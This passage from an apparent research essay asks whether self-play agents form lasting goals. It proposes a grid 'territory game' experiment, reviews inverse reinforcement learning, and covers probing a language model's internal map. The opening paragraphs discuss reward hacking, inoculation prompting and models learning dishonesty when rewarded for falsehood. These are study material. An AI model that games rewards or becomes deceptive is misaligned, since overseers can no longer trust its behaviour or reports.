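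Where inoculation works, models trained on the same behaviour develop different dispositions depending on the instructions they were given in training. This counts against the idea that rewarding an exploit simply teaches a model to aim at exploiting. It doesn't rule out that the model learned an aim, because a model that cheats with permission is also following instructions, and training may strengthen its tendency to do that instead. The explanations based on aims and on character may also overlap, since a character that a model has learned from text can have aims.

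Inoculation also does not reliably remove the unwanted disposition. Tan and colleagues found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out general misconduct in inoculated models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that unwanted behaviour can also appear under unrelated prompts. A disposition can remain even when ordinary situations seldom trigger it, as with the maze agents that rarely met their old goal.

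If the character explanation is right, bluffing in a game might be fairly safe to reward. The rules of poker permit it, and honest people bluff at cards, so a model that learns to bluff need not become more like a liar. The rules would work like an inoculation prompt. El and Zou's models, by contrast, were instructed to tell the truth, but the audience sometimes rewarded falsehood. Dishonesty learned this way seems more likely to spread, although their experiment didn't test this. If a model did become dishonest after self-play, the game might only have brought out a character it had learned from its training text. That would be weak evidence that competition creates aims, even if the character proved as lasting and harmful as an aim learned from the game.

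## How to test for a lasting goal in a multi-agent game

A small game could test self-play agents for all three kinds of persistence, without the complication of dispositions learned from text.

In a hypothetical game, two agents compete for territory on a grid. Whichever holds more squares at step 100 earns a reward of +1, and the other earns −1. An agent claims an empty square by standing on it, and can use ore to build a fence that stops its rival from taking the square. Leftover ore doesn't affect the reward. Researchers train the agents by self-play from random weights, and the agents learn to hoard ore because a large stock usually helps them hold their territory. From these games alone, researchers could not tell whether the agents want to win, hold territory or own ore, or have only habits.

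### Many rewards fit the same play

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward function the agent is maximising. This reward function can be any way of scoring situations, and need not be the one that trained the agent. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives two reasons why behaviour may not be enough to identify the reward function.

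Representational unidentifiability arises because some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, scoring four places 1, 2, 3 and 4 expresses the same preferences as scoring them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In general, *R* and α*R* + *c* are equivalent for any positive α and any constant *c*.

Two reward functions are experimentally unidentifiable when they would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer has watched. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a place *x*. It might value only *x*, or it might also value a place *y* on the way. Moving the walls shows that it also values *y*. Another arrangement shows that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four.

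New environments can therefore remove experimental unidentifiability but not representational unidentifiability, since equivalent reward functions produce the same behaviour in every environment. This limit is harmless, because the choice of units doesn't affect what the agent will do. Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter could rearrange the environment at will, the number of experiments needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of places. The experimenter finds the best and worst places, then offers the agent a choice between each other place and a gamble between those two. If the agent is indifferent between a place and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best one, that place is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best).

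The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for one fixed reward function everywhere, which people who expect only local behaviour deny. If an agent's habits happened to fit some reward function, the method would return that function even if the agent wasn't pursuing it. No experiment can rule out an agent that values everything equally, since such an agent might do anything.

Langosco and colleagues point out that experimental unidentifiability can also lead to goal misgeneralisation.

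### What a second player hides

When there are two players, behaviour reveals even less. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that one player's choices depend on its rewards only through an average over what the other player does:

Σ_b ν(*b*) · *R*(*a*, *b*)

Here *R*(*a*, *b*) is the player's reward when it does *a* and the other player does *b*, and ν(*b*) is the probability of *b*. Suppose the rival in the territory game attacks half the time. Hoarding ore might be worth 2 to the agent if the rival attacks and 0 otherwise, because the ore is useful only for defence, or it might be worth 1 either way. Both average 1, so the agent hoards equally in both cases. The difference would show only if the rival attacked more or less often.

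A player's best responses can even hide its preferences completely. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a match comes to value a match on heads at 3 instead of 1, and still loses 1 whenever the coins differ. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing, she still shows heads half the time, because otherwise her opponent could exploit her. If he shows heads with probability *q*, she is indifferent between her options when

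3*q* − (1 − *q*) = −*q* + (1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 1/3. Her fondness for heads changes his behaviour and not her own. *Periodic Strategies II* (2020) derives the general rule that a player's payoffs at such an equilibrium set a condition on the opponent's probabilities. Two territory agents that had come to value ore might likewise hoard no more than before, if each had adapted to the other.

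So researchers have to change the rival as well as the rules. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, prove that neither change can generally replace the other when a player's payoff may depend in any way on what both players do. With *M* situations and *B* possible rival actions, an observer needs two sets of rules and at least

(*MB* − 1)/(*M* − 1)

different rival policies, rounded up. With two situations and two rival actions, that makes three policies. The observer must also know how heavily the player discounts the future and how random its choices are.

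The rival policies must also differ substantially. Rivals that attack with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would be enough in theory, but Liu and Lin show that reducing the variation tenfold requires roughly a hundred times as much data. This is a serious problem for self-play, because an agent's saved earlier versions may play much like it does. Researchers should therefore write some very different rivals by hand.

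A player also acts on its beliefs about other players, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of methods for studying competing firms, describes evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs. Economists who assumed its beliefs were accurate would have underestimated the effects of competition.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent could take the same action to help, harm or manipulate someone. In their two-player model, a player maximises its own reward plus λ times the other's, where a negative λ means that it wants the other to do badly. They prove that an observer can separate λ from the agents' own rewards by watching the agents in several different groups, if the groups behave differently enough. The proof assumes that the agents know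 one another's rewards and that each agent's λ is the same towards everyone.

Methods for inferring rewards from competitive play often don't identify a unique reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs the whole set of rewards that fit the observed play, which shrinks to one only if the play provides enough independent equations. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates both the rewards and how reliably the players choose their better options. It has to fix the scale of the rewards first, because doubling both the rewards and the randomness would leave play unchanged. *MA-UITD* (2026) accounts for each agent's predictions of what the others will do, and looks for a compatible reward without claiming that it is the true one. Freihaut and Ramponi find an exception in zero-sum games where each player's action adds a separate amount to the result. This exception doesn't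 cover the territory game, because the value of a fence depends on whether the rival attacks.

### Making the ore useless

Creating situations in which the possible aims lead to different actions is therefore better than inferring a reward from ordinary play. During training, a fence costs one, two or three units of ore, and the agents can see the current price. The researchers then freeze the weights and set the price to zero. Ore now has no use, but the agents' skills at claiming and fencing squares still apply. An agent that wants ore only to buy fences should collect less as the price falls, and almost none at zero. An agent that values ore for its own sake, or collects it from habit, should keep collecting it.

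The agent must lose some territory each time it goes for ore. Rajcic and Søgaard note that in a maze without cheese, nobody can tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random, because no route is better than another. Similarly, if the ore lay on the way to good territory, we couldn't tell whether an agent that collected it wanted the ore or just the territory.

The agent might also keep hoarding because it misunderstands the new price. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that such beliefs can make an agent unpredictable even to an observer who knows its goal. In the paper's example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, but must now treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data but favour opposite treatments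 for these patients, and an observer can't tell from the AI's past choices which model it uses.

Researchers also need to check that the agent could pursue territory under the new rules. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's score with the score it would get by making full use of its abilities:

(*S*_actual − *S*_random)/(*S*_able − *S*_random)

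In one study, researchers asked language models to build towers from blocks and estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, often because they measured the blocks too few times.

In the territory game, the researchers could estimate *S*_able by removing the ore from the same maps. Suppose the trained agent holds 40 squares against a scripted rival without ore and 25 when useless ore is present, while a randomly moving agent holds 10. The result is (25 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 0.5, so the trained agent is using only half its demonstrated ability to gain territory. It is probably hoarding if its detours lead to ore, but confusion is the likelier explanation if it wanders or gets stuck. An agent that also plays badly without ore has failed the check, and its hoarding is weak evidence of its aims.

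Several comparisons would help to interpret the result:

- Untrained networks show how much ore an agent picks up by wandering.
- Trained agents that can't see the ore show how much a skilled player picks up by accident, like the invisible coin that Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun.
- Agents trained alone, in a world where floods take unfenced squares, show whether hoarding depends on competition. Ore must be as useful to them as it is to the self-play agents.
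- Ten or more training runs from different random seeds show whether the result is typical.

Persistent hoarding could still be a habit. To test this, the researchers put the ore behind movable blocks. In training, the agents pushed blocks aside to reach territory but never to reach ore. An agent that gives up squares to push a block away from useless ore is doing something training never rewarded. By varying how many squares an agent must give up for each unit of ore, the researchers could also check whether its choices fit a single scale, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents.

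### Changing the rival

The researchers next restore the price of fences and replace the rival with scripted ones. Against a rival that never attacks, fences are unnecessary, so ore is useless even though its price hasn't changed. An agent that aims to own ore should keep collecting it after either this change or the change in price, whereas an agent that habitually collects ore whenever the price is above zero would keep collecting it only after this one. Because the researchers wrote the rival's policy, they don't have to guess how it will behave, but they still need to consider what the agent expects it to do.

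Researchers can also make the rival stand still and let the agent either claim two squares or erase three of the rival's. An agent that wants territory for itself should claim the two squares, while one that wants the largest lead should erase the three. An agent that wants only to win has no reason to prefer either if it is already certain to win.

Finally, the researchers remove the rival. An agent that wants as much territory as possible would keep expanding, but one that wants only to hold more than its rival would be satisfied with a single square, and anything it did after that would be compatible with its aim. An empty map may also confuse an agent that has always had an opponent, so the researchers should repeat the check on its abilities with the rival gone.

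### Letting play continue

Agents may keep hoarding if the game continues after step 100, but that would be weak evidence that they care about the future, as it was for the agents that kept collecting shields. Giving agents a choice on the last step would be a better test.

In some training games, a sign shows that leftover ore will carry over to the next game. A separate training task teaches the agents to predict how much ore they will start with. Each policy update uses only the result of the current game, and the researchers don't copy the more successful agents or include later rewards in the critic's estimates. Training therefore gives the agents information about the next game without rewarding them for preparing for it.

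After training, the researchers give the agent a last-step choice like the one between an apple and a shield. On step 100, it has time to take either an empty square or some ore, which carries over to the next game in some tests but not in others. If the agent takes the ore only when it will carry over, that would suggest concern for the next game. If it takes the ore in both cases, that would look more like a habit, or an aim of owning ore at that moment. This choice must be rare in training, because otherwise training would penalise the agent for giving up territory.

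### Retraining the agents as partners

To test whether hoarding persists through further training, the researchers train the two agents to build a bridge together. Both earn reward for each finished section, and each unit of ore that either agent holds lowers both agents' reward by 0.1. A second group trains on the same task without any ore, and a third starts the task from random weights. Comparing the first two groups shows how much the penalty weakens hoarding, and the third shows how much hoarding the new task produces by itself.

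The researchers then return the agents to the territory game with free fences. They include maps where ore is the only object nearby, because in Brown and Young's model a penalty stops weakening a preference once the agent rarely acts on it. If an agent goes for the ore, the researchers put the ore behind blocks again to see whether the agent has kept more than an old route. They also repeat the retraining for different lengths of time, since a goal that survives an hour may not survive a day.

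### Judging an agent by its own map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers could distinguish an unusual aim from a mistaken belief. The team asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They let the model see the whole grid because it backtracked needlessly and walked into walls when parts were hidden, which would have made it hard to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of purpose.

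Researchers trained a probe to identify what was on each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time and usually placed the goal near its true position. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the map. Many errors may therefore have come from a wrong picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

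However, about 87 per cent of the moves were optimal in the real grid, which is more than on the decoded map, so some of the map's errors probably come from the probe rather than the model. Arghal and colleagues think part of the problem was choosing a single square each for the agent and the goal when the decoded positions were blurred. Allowing several candidate squares made more moves count as optimal, but extra squares would also raise that number by chance.

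The model was also drawn to keys it had no use for. When the grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key, compared with about half expected from random moves. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The territory agents start without such associations, so if they were drawn to useless ore, their training on the game would be the more likely cause.

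In the territory game, probes would decode where the agent thinks the ore is and what it thinks a fence costs. If an agent hoards ore while its decoded price is two, it may only be mistaken about what ore can buy. If the decoded price is zero, that explanation is much weaker. The researchers should then change the represented price and see whether hoarding changes as predicted. Arghal and colleagues tried a similar intervention, copying in activity from grids where the agent or goal had moved, but it affected the model's choices only when they changed every layer at once. They therefore showed that the map could be decoded, but not that the model used the decoded part to choose its moves.

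To test for an objective, the researchers would have to change how the agent ranks ore, because editing the price would only test a belief.

### What each view predicts

The table assumes that the agents pass the checks on their abilities. The view that goals are descriptions makes few predictions of its own, so its column shows how someone who holds it would interpret the results.

| Step | Lasting aims | Local behaviour | Goals as descriptions |
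|---|---|---|---|
| Ore becomes useless | Agents still give up squares for ore and find new ways to reach it, especially after varied training | Agents collect ore in familiar ways but rarely push blocks to reach it | The result shows whether "wants ore" or "wants territory" predicts better |
| The rival stands still or disappears | Agents pursue the same outcome by methods that suit the new situation | Responses that depend on the rival stop or misfire | A goal persists if one short description covers play with and without the rival |
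| Play continues after the result | Agents may give up the last square, but only when ore carries over | The carry-over sign makes no difference | A goal includes later games if adding them improves prediction |
| Hoarding costs reward in a shared task | Hoarding weakens, but new ways of getting ore appear when the penalty is gone | Old responses survive only where the new task rarely triggered them | A goal survives if its description still predicts choices in unfamiliar positions |
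| Researchers edit the network | Changing how the agent ranks ore changes what it pursues | Edits change particular responses | The agent can have a goal even if no separate part contains it |

Several outcomes would not distinguish an aim from a habit. If the agents stop hoarding when ore becomes useless, they might have a lasting aim of winning or a habit that depends on the price. If they collect useless ore only by familiar routes, an aim and a habit explain this equally well. Hoarding that disappears during a long retraining wouldn't rule out a lasting aim, since people who expect such aims also think that enough training directly against one can remove it. And an agent that doesn't save ore for the next game may still have an aim that ends at step 100.

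Purely local behaviour would have most trouble explaining an agent that knew ore was useless, gave up territory to get it by new methods, and did so again after the shared task had penalised hoarding. Shard theory could still explain this as a strong drive towards ore, which the agent's surroundings might activate, unless the agent pursued ore just as consistently when researchers changed those surroundings. Someone who regards goals as descriptions of behaviour could accept either result.
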